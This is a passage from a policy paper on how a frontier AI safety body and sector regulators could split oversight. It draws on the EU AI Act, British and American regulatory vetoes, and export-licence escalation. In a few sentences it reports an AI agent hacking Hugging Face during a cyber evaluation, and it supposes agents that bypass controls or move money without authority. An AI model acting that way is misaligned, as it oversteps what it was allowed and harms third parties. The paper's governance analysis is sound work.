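A member state may choose a different authority for products or finance if it ensures coordination. National authorities also supervise deployers, unless the deployer belongs to the same corporate group as a provider supervised by the AI Office. A bank that buys an agent from a frontier developer therefore answers to a national authority, while the developer answers to the AI Office for the same agent.

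The software in the hospital case would probably count as a medical device, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous interactions can be one. A national authority would then supervise the hospital's product, even if the model's developer had built it, and the Commission would still be responsible for the model. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that refuses. The EU therefore has both authorities that the hospital dispute requires.

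The Omnibus did add some links between them. Article 75(1d) requires the AI Office to notify the authority responsible for a national market before taking a system off that market. This requirement does not mention models, although withdrawing one model could disable hundreds of systems. For models, the same paragraph imposes only a duty to consult other authorities "where appropriate". A country that copied this arrangement would be wise to require notice for models too.

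A national authority that suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises can also ask the Office to act, and Article 75(2a) gives the Office up to four months to say whether it will. Article 88(2) allows similar requests about models. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel for these complaints.

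The AI Office has gained considerable powers similar to those of EU competition regulators, including inspections and continuing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But it has few people to use them. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

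Many of the duties that national authorities will enforce have not yet begun. The requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks*, Clancy (2024) reported a policymaker's warning that the Commission's new role could conflict with the European Central Bank's rules on the models banks use. It is too early to know whether that warning was justified.

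### Large developers or everyone else

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample clause covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. A safety body with this remit could examine everything a covered firm does that affects frontier risk, and the sector regulators would deal with the other firms.

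They argue that some of the worst risks come from a developer's conduct or from a combination of models, rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal the method for training a powerful system, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety controls. Two models that are safe separately might be dangerous together, for instance if one can act on its own and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon. A regulator whose powers cover only individual models could miss all of these risks.

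A drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. The authors argue that frontier AI looks more like finance because developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

Spending is also easier to check than training compute. An official can read a company's accounts without deciding whether to count a training run that failed and had to restart. Although a spending test does not measure whether a model is safe, it determines who is covered before any dispute begins, much as a financial firm's size can determine which rules apply to it.

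Firm-based rules can miss a dangerous model made by a small firm. Such a firm might modify a large developer's published model or find a cheaper way to train its own, and a company that spends $100 million a year would fall far below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want firm-based rules to replace all others. A safety body would need at least a reserve power over smaller developers. Large developers would fall under two bodies whenever they sold products in a regulated industry. A frontier company that offers a medical chatbot would answer to the safety body for its security and to the health regulator for the chatbot's advice.

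### How bad the harm could be

A line based on severity best fits the reason for having a safety body. The safety body would take any case that could cause harm above a set level and would have the power to stop the model. Sector regulators would keep all other cases. California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, includes an example of such a level. Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise its "critical harms" as certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, although the bill used them to set developers' duties, not to divide work between agencies.

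Even a threshold in dollars doesn't settle which harms should be added together. If a chatbot overcharges 12 million customers by $50 each, the total is $600 million, and the safety body would have to handle a billing dispute. To prevent this, the law would have to count only harm from a single event, or from events with a common cause that could get out of control.

The other difficulty is how to treat probability. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone do $10 billion of damage. Its expected damage is $10 million, half that of a lending tool that is certain to overcharge customers by $20 million. If the threshold uses expected damage, the safety body has more reason to oversee the lending tool than the model. If it uses the worst possible outcome, almost any capable model qualifies, because someone can imagine a disaster involving it. A workable rule needs both a level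 of harm and a minimum probability, but nobody can estimate the probability well for a new model.

Dividing oversight by severity would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties, unless the law required testing of every large developer regardless of what it expected to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may avoid investigating such properties if they trigger regulation.

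### Training, release and use

Under a division by stage, the safety body could halt training or forbid a release, and sector regulators would take over once customers began using the model. This line is easy to apply in theory because officials can usually tell whether a product is on sale. It would also focus expert attention on the period before release, when the developer can still keep the model to itself.

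However, frontier models don't pass through these stages once and in order. A developer may use an unreleased model internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of one that trades on financial markets. The financial regulator would have a legitimate interest in the trades even though no customer had bought anything. After release, the developer may update the model many times, and if each update counts as a new release, the case returns to the safety body each time.

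Testing can harm outsiders too. Stan writes that the new EU powers came days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that the hack happened during a cyber evaluation. A sector regulator that waited for a product to reach the market would have had nothing to inspect, and neither would a safety body that dealt only with releases.

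This line is more useful for setting out when the safety body must look at a model than for limiting the body's authority. The Commons committee's proposed regulator could act at all three stages.

### Scientific findings and policy judgements

Legislators could also let both bodies work on the same case and divide the questions between them, as US drug law does. The Controlled Substances Act places drugs in five schedules, with the strictest controls in Schedule I. The Attorney General decides whether to add a drug or move it between schedules, and has delegated this decision to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Before the DEA starts the formal process, 21 U.S.C. 811(b) requires it to ask the Department of Health and Human Services for a scientific and medical evaluation and a recommendation.

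The health department's conclusions bind the DEA on scientific and medical matters. If the health department recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the DEA cannot control it. Otherwise, the DEA weighs those conclusions alongside its own evidence, such as how people obtain and abuse the drug, and decides whether the whole record justifies control.

Scientific and policy questions are hard to separate. A drug's potential for abuse depends on its chemistry and on how people behave. A recommendation against controlling a drug is partly a policy judgement, but it still binds the DEA. In 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised that the scientific findings bind the DEA only until it begins formal rulemaking. After that, the DEA must give them significant deference.

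The procedure can also be slow, because the law only requires the health department to finish its evaluation within a "reasonable time". When a drug poses an imminent hazard, section 811(h) lets the DEA place it in Schedule I temporarily, for two years and possibly a third. The DEA must notify the health department and consider its comments, but it doesn't have to wait for the full evaluation.

In the hospital case, the safety body might find that the model gave usable help with an attack in 3 of 100 attempts. The health regulator could not dispute that figure, but could still argue that hospitals should keep the model while the developer fixes it. The health regulator's own scientific findings, such as how many patients a sudden shutdown would harm, should bind the safety body in the same way. American drug law has no such two-way arrangement because only one of its two agencies supplies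 the science.

A statute based on this division would need to list which findings are binding. "The safeguards failed in 3 of 100 attempts" is a finding, but "the safeguards are adequate" is partly a policy judgement because it depends on how much risk people should accept. If the safety body could make that judgement binding, it would control the policy decision while presenting it as a scientific finding.

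Someone also has to start the process, because a risk gets no finding unless someone asks for one. Under US drug law, the health department or any interested party can request a proceeding. An AI law could give the same right to sector regulators, hospitals and researchers.

### Four hard cases

The table applies each dividing line to four cases that more than one authority could claim. In the chatbot column, "conduct regulator" means whichever authority protects young users, such as Ofcom in Britain.

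| Line | A bank's agent moves money without authority | A chatbot harms children | A model can find and exploit software flaws | A developer publishes a model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or use | Financial regulator; safety body if the model is at fault | Conduct regulator; safety body if the model is at fault | Safety body | Safety body for the model; sector regulators for each use |
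| Firm | Financial regulator for the bank; safety body for a large developer | Safety body if a large developer runs it; otherwise conduct regulator | Safety body, unless the developer is small | Safety body, unless the developer is small |
| Severity | Financial regulator, until losses could spread | Conduct regulator, unless the law adds the harms together | Safety body, if an attack is likely enough | Safety body, if the possible harm is severe |
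| Stage | Financial regulator | Conduct regulator | Safety body until release | Safety body until publication |
| Question | Safety body explains the fault; financial regulator decides what the bank must do | Scientists assess the harm; conduct regulator sets the limits | Safety body measures the ability; policymakers decide who may use it | Safety body estimates the danger; policymakers decide on publication |

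Most of the lines assign the bank's agent to the financial regulator, but the EU's AI Act may not. Article 74(6) covers only high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance* explains that the Act lists just two high-risk uses in finance, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. An agent that makes payments appears to fall outside both, so the Act would not automatically give the financial regulator the AI side of the case, though the regulator could still use ordinary banking law against the bank. This is a common problem with dividing powers by a list of uses, because the people who write the list cannot foresee every product.

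Which authority supervises a chatbot can depend more on who owns it than on the harm it does. Suppose one model encourages children to hurt themselves through its developer's own app, a start-up's companion app and an independent manufacturer's talking toy. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office would supervise the developer's app, while national authorities would supervise the start-up's app and the toy. Each authority might miss that the model was the common cause, which is a reason to make them all report such incidents to the safety body, even when they keep the case.

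A model that can exploit software flaws is useful both to people defending hospitals and banks and to people attacking them. The safety body is best placed to measure this ability, however the line is drawn. But if it restricts access to the model, a hospital may be unable to find weaknesses that an attacker already knows about. Health and financial regulators should therefore have a say in who may use the model, even if the safety body oversees it. A line based on severity works badly here, because until the first serious attack, regulators can only argue about how likely one is.

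Once a model's weights are published, sector regulators can still punish a hospital that misuses the model, but no authority can retrieve the copies. Someone may also remove the safeguards and pass on the altered version, and may be too small for a firm-based rule to cover. A body that wants to prevent an irreversible release therefore has to act before publication. The safety body should consult sector regulators before it acts, since they will have to deal with the model's uses for as long as copies exist.

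No single line works for all four cases, but they fail in different ways. A firm's spending and the identity of the model are usually known before anything goes wrong, so they suit the rule that gives the safety body its authority. Severity is a better reason for moving a case from one body to another once evidence arrives. Dividing the work by question helps with cases that both bodies must handle. I expect a law that combines the lines this way to leave fewer gaps than a law that relies on only one, though no country has tested the combination.

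### Unassigned risks and cases that change

Any list of responsibilities will miss some risks, so the law needs a *residual clause* that determines who handles them. One simple option is to give them all to the safety body. But that body could then spend its time on misleading election leaflets and faulty booking systems, which would recreate the competition for attention that a separate body should avoid.

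A better rule would require the first authority that receives credible evidence to keep the case until another accepts it in writing. Ofcom, for example, could not dismiss a complaint about AI-generated election material simply because it might belong to the Electoral Commission. Some cases would start with the wrong regulator, but every case would have a regulator responsible for it. The authority holding the case would need the power to demand information from the developer, and would have to tell the safety body within a few days if the fault might lie in a frontier model.

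The law also needs a rule for moving a case from a sector regulator to the safety body when the likely harm grows. The trigger should be something officials can observe. Otherwise, a regulator may keep an important case too long or pass on a troublesome one too soon. For example, a sector regulator could have to refer a case when the same fault appears in a second industry, or when an agent gets around a control meant to stop it. The safety body could also claim a case if its own tests found a capability above a published limit.

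Speed matters more here than in ordinary supervision. The EU's four-month limit for answering a national authority's request may be reasonable for a labelling dispute, but it is far too long if someone is using a model to attack hospitals. The temporary power in US drug law is a better template for urgent cases because it allows quick action, with the scientific evaluation to follow.

When a case moves from one authority to another, the evidence has to move with it. Article 75a(8) of the AI Act limits the use of information that the AI Office collects under its new powers to the purposes of that Act. A recital to the Omnibus adds that authorities need the company's agreement to use information from AI Act cases to enforce the EU's rules for online platforms, or the reverse. These limits protect companies from having information collected for one purpose and used for another, but they could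 also prevent a financial supervisor from using what the AI Office knows about a bank's AI agent. A law on transferring cases should allow the receiving authority to use evidence about the fault itself and require both authorities to give trade secrets the same protection.

When a sector regulator transfers a case to the safety body, it should keep part of the case. Suppose a bank's AI agent sends £40,000 to the wrong accounts, and the financial regulator orders the bank to switch it off. A week later, an electricity company reports that an agent built on the same model has bypassed one of its controls. The safety body takes over responsibility for the fault in the model and decides whether other firms may keep using it. The order against the bank stays in force until the safety body has dealt with the fault, and the financial regulator continues to make the bank repay its customers.

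## How existing vetoes between regulators are written and used

Moving a case from one regulator to another decides who leads it, but two regulators can still have power over the same AI system and want opposite things done with it. Some laws let one regulator block the other. British financial law, American banking law and American water law all contain such a veto, and California does something similar by requiring driverless taxi companies to get permits from two agencies.

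### Blocking a regulator or stopping a firm

A restraint veto applies to another regulator, unlike a stop power, which applies to a firm. When the PRA vetoes an FCA action concerning a bank, it sends its order to the FCA and the bank carries on as before. If the PRA wants the bank to stop doing something, it has to use its separate powers over the bank.

The effect of a restraint veto on the public depends on what the blocked regulator was about to do. A firm can keep operating if the veto blocks a fine, a recall or a new consumer rule, but it can't start operating if the veto blocks its licence.

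If Parliament gave the AI safety body in the hospital case a veto worded exactly like the PRA's, the safety body would have nothing to forbid, because the health regulator wants to leave the model in place and isn't proposing any action. If Parliament gave the veto to the health regulator instead, that regulator could forbid the withdrawal order. The model would keep running in both cases. To take it offline, the safety body needs the power to order it stopped, and that order is final only if nobody else can veto it.

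### The PRA's veto over the FCA

Section 3I of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the PRA direct the FCA not to take a specified action when three conditions hold.

Before the PRA can use its veto, the FCA must be proposing to regulate firms that the PRA authorises, whether one bank, a class of banks or all of them. The veto also covers proposals to use the FCA's insolvency powers, for example by asking a court to wind up such a firm. The PRA therefore cannot use the veto to undo a completed action or to make the FCA act.

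The second condition is that the PRA believes the FCA's action may threaten the stability of the British financial system, make a firm fail in a way that damages the system, or threaten the continuity of core services. Core services are everyday banking functions such as taking deposits and making payments.

Finally, the PRA must believe that a direction is necessary to avoid that harm.

The Act sets no minimum probability. "May" covers a small chance as well as a large one, and the PRA only has to form an opinion, without having to prove its case. A court could review whether the opinion was lawful and rational, as it can with most decisions by public bodies, but it would be reluctant to replace a bank supervisor's judgement with its own. The necessity condition is harder to meet, because the PRA cannot satisfy it if a milder step would be enough.

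The PRA can forbid the FCA to take an action at all, or forbid only a specified way of taking it. In the earlier example, paying £3 billion in compensation at once would cut the bank's capital ratio from 8% to 5%, below the legal minimum. The PRA could direct the FCA not to demand the money in a single payment. If the bank paid £1 billion a year, the ratio would fall only to 7% in the first year, and later profits might cover the rest. Customers would wait longer but keep their claim.

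A direction can last for a fixed period or until the PRA revokes it. The section sets no maximum length, so when a direction has no end date, the default is that the FCA holds back and the bank stays open unless the PRA revokes it.

The FCA may refuse to comply only if, in its own opinion, compliance would break an international obligation of the United Kingdom. A restrained body does not usually judge its own exemption. Until the end of 2020, the exemption also covered EU obligations. Much of British financial regulation came from EU law at the time, so Brexit probably made the veto stronger. HM Treasury's *Post Legislative Scrutiny* (2021) mentions that the Treasury also had the power in those years to direct the regulators not to take an action that would conflict with EU obligations.

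Parliament has exempted some of the FCA's powers from the PRA's veto, including its competition powers. When a firm that both regulators would supervise, such as a new bank, applies for authorisation, the PRA runs the application but needs the FCA's consent, as the FCA and PRA's *Memorandum of Understanding* explains. The PRA cannot use a direction to override the FCA's refusal, though it has a veto over the FCA once the bank is open.

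That memorandum, which the regulators replaced with a new version in April 2024, also described how a veto would work. The PRA's Board would take the final decision, but the PRA should first seek a meeting between the two chief executives, by telephone if time was short, and make every effort to ensure that the FCA understood its thinking. The PRA had to consult the FCA, put the direction in writing, give reasons and send a copy to the Treasury.

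The Treasury would then lay the papers before Parliament, unless the PRA considered that publishing them was against the public interest "for the time being". This exception is reasonable, since announcing that the PRA has blocked compensation because a bank might fail could start the run on deposits that the veto was meant to prevent. But it also lets the PRA decide when Parliament learns of the PRA's own decision, and the memorandum set no deadline for ending the secrecy.

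The PRA appears never to have used the veto, although a direction could have been kept secret. None is publicly known, and the PRA's 2025/26 annual report describes regular coordination with the FCA without mentioning one (PRA, 2026). Parliament has nevertheless extended the veto. A 2013 Act added the ground about core services, which took effect in 2019, and a 2023 Act extended the veto to the FCA's powers over "designated activities", which are financial activities that the FCA can regulate even when the firm doing them needs no licence.

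The FCA holds a similar veto over the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees card networks and bank transfers. The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 set up that regulator and allowed the FCA to direct it not to act. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the Payment Systems Regulator and move its work into the FCA, which requires an Act of Parliament. The veto lasts only until that merger takes effect. After that, disagreements that would have needed a written direction will be between two departments of the FCA, and Parliament will be less likely to hear of them.

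### What Parliament said about the PRA's veto

The government expected the PRA to use the proposed veto only in exceptional circumstances, because the threshold was high and the PRA would have to account for each use. The House of Commons Treasury Committee examined the proposal before the law passed and was not persuaded. In *Financial Services Bill* (2012), the committee accepted that the veto would rarely be used, but said that whether one regulator should be able to overrule another was a question of principle, regardless of how often it happened.

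The committee also thought that if anyone had a veto, it should be the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the part of the Bank of England responsible for the stability of the whole financial system, rather than the PRA. The minister replied that the FPC would not know enough about individual firms unless it repeated the PRA's supervision.

The committee wanted the veto to go to the body with the relevant objective, the minister wanted it to go to the body with the relevant information, and both had a point. Legislators drafting an AI law would face the same choice. They could give the veto to a Cabinet committee, which can weigh an attack on a water network against disruption on hospital wards, or to a safety body that has tested the model. The minister's argument is stronger when a decision is needed within hours, because a committee new to the model will mostly repeat what the testers tell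 it.

Richard Saunders, chief executive of the Investment Management Association, worried that the veto might put the prudential strength of banks ahead of consumer protection, according to Actuarial Post's *IMA says the Financial Services Bill provides an opportunity for radical reform*. He added that this could sometimes be appropriate. His members managed other people's savings, so they had an interest in both how banks treated customers and whether banks survived.

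The Treasury Committee asked for a later statutory review of the veto if the government insisted on creating it. It also complained that the Commons committee examining the bill line by line had given the veto too little attention. The government kept the veto and gave it to the PRA.

### The American council that can set aside consumer rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and gave other financial regulators a way to overrule it. Section 1023 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council set aside all or part of a CFPB rule. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, and its ten voting members include the heads of the main banking and markets regulators and the director of the CFPB.

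The Council must find that the rule "would put" the safety and soundness of the American banking system, or the stability of the financial system, at risk. That is a harder standard to meet than the PRA's "may", and the likely failure of one medium-sized bank would not normally be enough. Two-thirds of the serving members, or seven out of ten, must also vote for the finding. If the CFPB's director votes against it, seven of the other nine must agree.

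To start the process, an agency on the Council must file a petition within ten days of the rule's publication, and it must first have tried in good faith to settle its concerns with the CFPB. The Council's chair can suspend the rule for up to 90 days while the members consider the petition. If they don't decide in time, the rule stands. The petition and the decision are published in the Federal Register, and a court can review a decision to set a rule aside. Section 1023 does not cover enforcement, so even after the Council set aside a rule, the CFPB could still sue a bank for breaking another law.

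The Council has never set aside a rule, but in 2017 one regulator openly considered asking it to. That July the CFPB finalised a rule on arbitration clauses, which appear in many bank contracts and send disputes to a private arbitrator. The rule would have stopped firms from using these clauses to block class actions, in which many customers sue together. Keith Noreika, the acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, said the rule might threaten the banks' safety and soundness, and asked the CFPB for its data. The CFPB's director, Richard Cordray, replied that the rule was expected to cost the whole industry about $1 billion a year, which was small compared with the banks' profits.

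Noreika did not file a petition by the deadline. Congress was already considering a repeal under a law that lets it cancel recent regulations by a simple majority. The House voted for repeal in July. The Senate did so in October by 51 votes to 50, with the Vice President breaking the tie. President Trump signed the repeal on 1 November.

Congress could overturn the rule by majority vote without finding that it endangered the banking system, so the episode reveals little about how the Council would have judged the rule. It does show that regulated firms and their allies will use an easier way to block a rule if one exists. Even if an AI law includes a carefully drafted veto, ministers or legislators may settle the hard cases outside the veto process.

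### The Environmental Protection Agency and the Army's permits

In the United States, anyone who wants to put earth, rock or dredged material into a protected river or wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can forbid or restrict the use of a site for this purpose under section 404(c) of the Clean Water Act. Like the PRA's veto, this is an order to another regulator, but it stops the developer from going ahead.

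The EPA must determine that the discharge will have an "unacceptable adverse effect" on municipal water supplies, fisheries, shellfish beds, wildlife or recreation areas. Its regulations define this as an effect likely to cause significant degradation or loss, so the EPA does not have to be certain. By using the word "unacceptable", Congress left the EPA to judge how much damage people should tolerate.

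The process is public and slow. A regional EPA office proposes the veto, invites comments and usually holds a hearing. The EPA consults the Corps and publishes its findings and reasons. The Corps cannot issue the permit while the process is under way, which protects the river in the meantime.

The EPA counts 14 completed vetoes since 1972, or about one for every 140,000 of the estimated two million activities that the Corps has authorised. This ratio makes the veto look rarer than it is in practice, because most of those authorisations cover small works, such as a culvert under a road, that the EPA would not consider vetoing. A more useful count would cover only the large projects to which the EPA objected, including those that developers redesigned or abandoned after the objection.

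A regulator can also veto a permit after it has been issued. The Corps approved waste disposal from the Spruce No. 1 coal mine in West Virginia in 2007, and the EPA withdrew permission for most of the disposal sites in 2011. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that the law allowed the withdrawal. The ruling makes permits less secure for the firms that hold them, but it lets the EPA act on evidence that emerges after a permit is issued. AI regulators will often get evidence late too, since users can find a dangerous capability months after a model's release.

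The best-known recent veto concerns the Pebble Mine, a proposed copper and gold mine in Alaska upstream of the Bristol Bay salmon fishery. The EPA proposed restrictions in 2014, withdrew them in 2019 under the first Trump administration, and completed a veto in January 2023 under President Biden. The Corps had already refused the mine a permit in 2020, but the EPA's veto also restricts similar mining plans submitted later.

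The developer and the state of Alaska sued in 2024 to overturn the veto. The second Trump administration said in 2025 that it was open to reconsidering the veto, which was still in force at the start of 2026 with the case undecided. The EPA reversed its position twice between 2014 and 2023, although the law and the salmon changed little. A safety body whose head can be dismissed by the government at will could reverse its position on a frontier model in the same way.

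### Two permits for a driverless taxi

In California, a company that wants to charge passengers for driverless rides needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which judges whether the cars can drive safely, and another from the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Neither agency has a veto over the other, but the service cannot start if either refuses a permit and must stop if either later withdraws one.

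On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were getting in the way of fire engines. A week later a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

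On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, and the commission suspended its own permission the same day. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. It also said that Cruise had not shown it video of the dragging at their first meeting, which Cruise disputed.

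The DMV could suspend Cruise's permit without the commission's agreement, even though the commission had approved a larger service only eleven weeks earlier. The DMV's regulations let it suspend a permit immediately when public safety requires it, and the company can contest the decision afterwards. The suspension was public and had no end date. Cruise never resumed driverless rides in San Francisco, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

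Companies still need both permits, but California has been adding smaller sanctions. A law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Draft DMV regulations from 2025 would let the agency restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather. These options matter because a regulator whose only sanction is a ban may wait too long to use it.

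British legislators considered a version of the two-permit rule for bank executives. The draft of the 2012 law required the PRA only to consult the FCA before approving a bank's senior managers. The FSA warned Parliament about a Dutch case in which two regulators under a similar rule could not agree whether a company's chief financial officer was fit for the job. The dispute reached the press, and the finance ministry failed to resolve it. The Dutch government then proposed letting one regulator lead on authorisations and giving the other a veto. The Joint Committee's *Draft Financial Services Bill* recommended that the PRA should need the FCA's consent before approving anyone with significant influence over a firm that both supervised.

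### What an AI law would copy from each model

| | PRA and FCA | Council and CFPB | EPA and Army Corps | California's two permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | PRA alone | Two-thirds of the Council | EPA alone | Either agency |
| Trigger | FCA action that may threaten the system, a firm whose failure would harm it, or core services | Rule that would endanger the banking or financial system | Unacceptable damage to water supplies, wildlife, fisheries or recreation | Failure to meet either agency's conditions |
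| Standard of proof | PRA's opinion, plus necessity | Formal finding by seven of ten members | Written finding that serious damage is likely | Applicant must satisfy both; DMV can suspend at once for safety |
| Default | FCA holds back; bank continues | Rule stands unless the Council acts | Corps cannot issue the permit during the process | No service without both permits |
| Publicity | Parliament, unless the PRA delays publication | Federal Register | Public comment and published reasons | Public decisions |
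| Recorded use | None known | None | 14 since 1972 | DMV suspended Cruise in October 2023 |

The PRA and the Oversight Council use their vetoes to block another regulator's intervention, so the firm can keep operating as before. The EPA and the California agencies can stop the risky activity from going ahead. The PRA's kind of veto puts safety first in banking, where prudential regulators fear that a firm will suddenly stop operating. An AI safety body will usually fear that a dangerous model will stay in use. If it had only the PRA's kind of veto, it could stop other regulators from acting against a developer, but it would have no power to protect the public from the model.

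A safety body would still find a restraint veto useful in a few cases where another regulator proposes an action that would increase the danger. A competition authority might order a developer to share a model's weights with smaller rivals, which could irreversibly release a model whose risks had been contained. A data protection authority might order a company to delete user records while the safety body is using them to trace an attack.

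For a new frontier model, the EPA and California arrangements work better, because the model stays unreleased until the regulators agree. They work less well once people depend on the model. Cruise had a few hundred cars in San Francisco, and its passengers could take another taxi on the night of the suspension. The hospitals in the earlier example have no other software ready and no clerks to do the work by hand. For them, the British Act's power to block only a specified *manner* of acting would be useful. A health regulator with that power could object to an overnight shutdown and insist on a week's notice, but could not keep the model running for good.

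### What rare use shows

Supporters of a veto often point out that nobody uses it, and the British government made this argument in advance. Several explanations fit the PRA's record, and each has different lessons for AI.

The PRA's veto may influence the FCA without being used, because the FCA anticipates it. Suppose the FCA plans 100 actions against banks in a year and the PRA objects to six. After a phone call, the FCA changes five of its plans and the PRA drops its sixth objection. The official record shows no vetoes, although the PRA's power may have changed five decisions. A veto is published only when the regulators fail to settle, perhaps because one misjudged how strongly the other felt.

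In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), Charles Cameron found a related pattern among American presidents. They veto a tiny share of all bills, most of which are uncontroversial, but a much larger share of the important ones when the other party controls Congress. The threat of a veto also often wins concessions, so the average veto rate makes the power look far less important than it is.

The PRA may also never have had occasion to use its veto. British banks paid about £38 billion in compensation for mis-sold payment protection insurance, much of it after the PRA opened in 2013, with no known veto. But the payments were spread over years and fell mainly on large banks that could absorb them. A sudden bill of that size for a weak bank would have tested the veto. If so, the lack of known vetoes doesn't show whether the power would work when needed.

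The PRA might hesitate to use the veto even when it should. Blocking compensation would anger customers and, if the news leaked, could alarm depositors. An AI safety body with the power to stop a model used in thousands of products could hesitate too, because its officials would know that a shutdown causes visible harm on the first day, while the public would never see the attack it prevented. If the body issued no stop orders for ten years, that could be because the models were safe or because officials were afraid to act.

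Counting vetoes cannot show which of these explanations is right, but a record of warnings would help. An AI law could require each regulator to log every formal objection it makes to another's plans and what changed as a result. If the details would help an attacker, the law could delay their publication until a fixed date. If a dozen objections had led to a dozen revised plans, a parliamentary committee could see that the veto power was working without formal use. If the safety body had instead dropped its objections without any change to the plans, the committee would have good reason to ask why.

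## Consultation, escalation and outside arbiters

Few regulators can veto each other, so most have to settle their disagreements in other ways. Some laws only require them to consult each other. Others require them to escalate the dispute to more senior officials by fixed dates, or refer it to an *arbiter*, a third party such as a minister, a committee or a court.

### What a duty to consult can compel

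Section 3D of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act requires the PRA and the FCA to coordinate, even when neither is considering the section 3I veto. Each must consult the other before acting in a way that may materially harm the other's objectives. But the duty applies only as far as it is compatible with each regulator's own objectives and is not too burdensome. A regulator whose aims conflict with the other's can therefore argue that it need not consult, although consultation would be most useful in that situation.

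Section 3E requires the two regulators to keep a written memorandum on coordination. The current FCA and PRA memorandum, signed in March 2024, uses three levels of involvement. A regulator that must *notify* the other tells it before acting. If it must *consult*, it asks for the other's views but may still go ahead. If it needs *consent*, it cannot act while the other refuses. For example, the PRA needs the FCA's consent to let a bank take up a new regulated activity, but only has to consult the FCA before cancelling the bank's permission altogether. Requiring more agreement to allow a new activity than to stop a firm would also be sensible for frontier models.

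When the regulators are about to issue incompatible rules, staff take the problem to the FCA's chief executive and the Bank of England's Deputy Governor for Prudential Regulation. If those two cannot agree, it goes to the FCA's Board and the Prudential Regulation Committee. The memorandum sets no deadline for these steps, and the regulators cannot appeal to anyone above the two boards. Each of the two officials sits on the other's governing body, so the FCA's chief executive is a member of the committee that would decide on a veto.

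A regulator must coordinate with the other before acting against a particular firm only if it reasonably believes the action is materially relevant to the other's objectives, so an official in a hurry could decide that it is not. The main check comes afterwards, in a six-monthly review of the regulators' cooperation that takes account of complaints from firms. The regulators summarise the results in their annual reports.

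The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has even less power. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom set it up in 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. Membership is voluntary. The members share research, publish a joint work plan and have run a service that gave firms one informal answer to questions involving several regulators. The forum cannot make a member hand over information, delay a decision or accept the view of the other three.

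Such cooperation works best when one member has legal powers of its own. In 2021 Google planned to stop its Chrome browser from supporting third-party cookies, which advertisers use to follow people between websites. The change promised more privacy but could also have strengthened Google against rival advertising firms. The CMA and the Information Commissioner's Office published a joint statement on how to reconcile privacy with competition. In February 2022, after taking the privacy regulator's advice, the CMA accepted commitments from Google that made the regulators' common position binding under competition law.

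In the hospital case, a duty to consult would ensure that the safety body knew about the wards before ordering the model's withdrawal, and that the health regulator had seen the test results. Consultation would settle some disputes, because one side had only lacked a fact. But if the two regulators still disagreed, the duty would not require either to give way.

### An appeal with a deadline at every step

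Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, shows how a government can force a decision. It covers applications to the US Commerce Department for licences to export goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review any application, and they often disagree with Commerce about how much risk a sale carries.

| Step | Who acts, and how | Limit in days |
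|---|---|---|
| Referral | Commerce checks the application and sends it to the other departments | 9 |
| Recommendation | Each department recommends approval or denial | 30 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce official, hears the departments and decides | 14 |
| First appeal | A Senate-confirmed official of a dissenting department must sign it | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries decide by majority vote | 11 |
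| Second appeal | The head of the dissenting department must sign it | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries decide by majority vote | 11 |
| Last appeal | The head of a dissenting department writes to the President | 5 |

The limits add up to 90 days, by which time the government must have decided the application or referred it to the President, who has no deadline. Time spent on some steps, such as checks on the foreign buyer, doesn't count toward the limits, so a case can last longer.

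A department that gives no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection, so it cannot block a sale by ignoring it. If a department does not appeal within five days, the last decision stands. Each appeal also needs a more senior signature than the one before. An official at the Defense Department who opposes a sale must persuade an assistant secretary, and later the Secretary, to spend time on it, which discourages weak objections.

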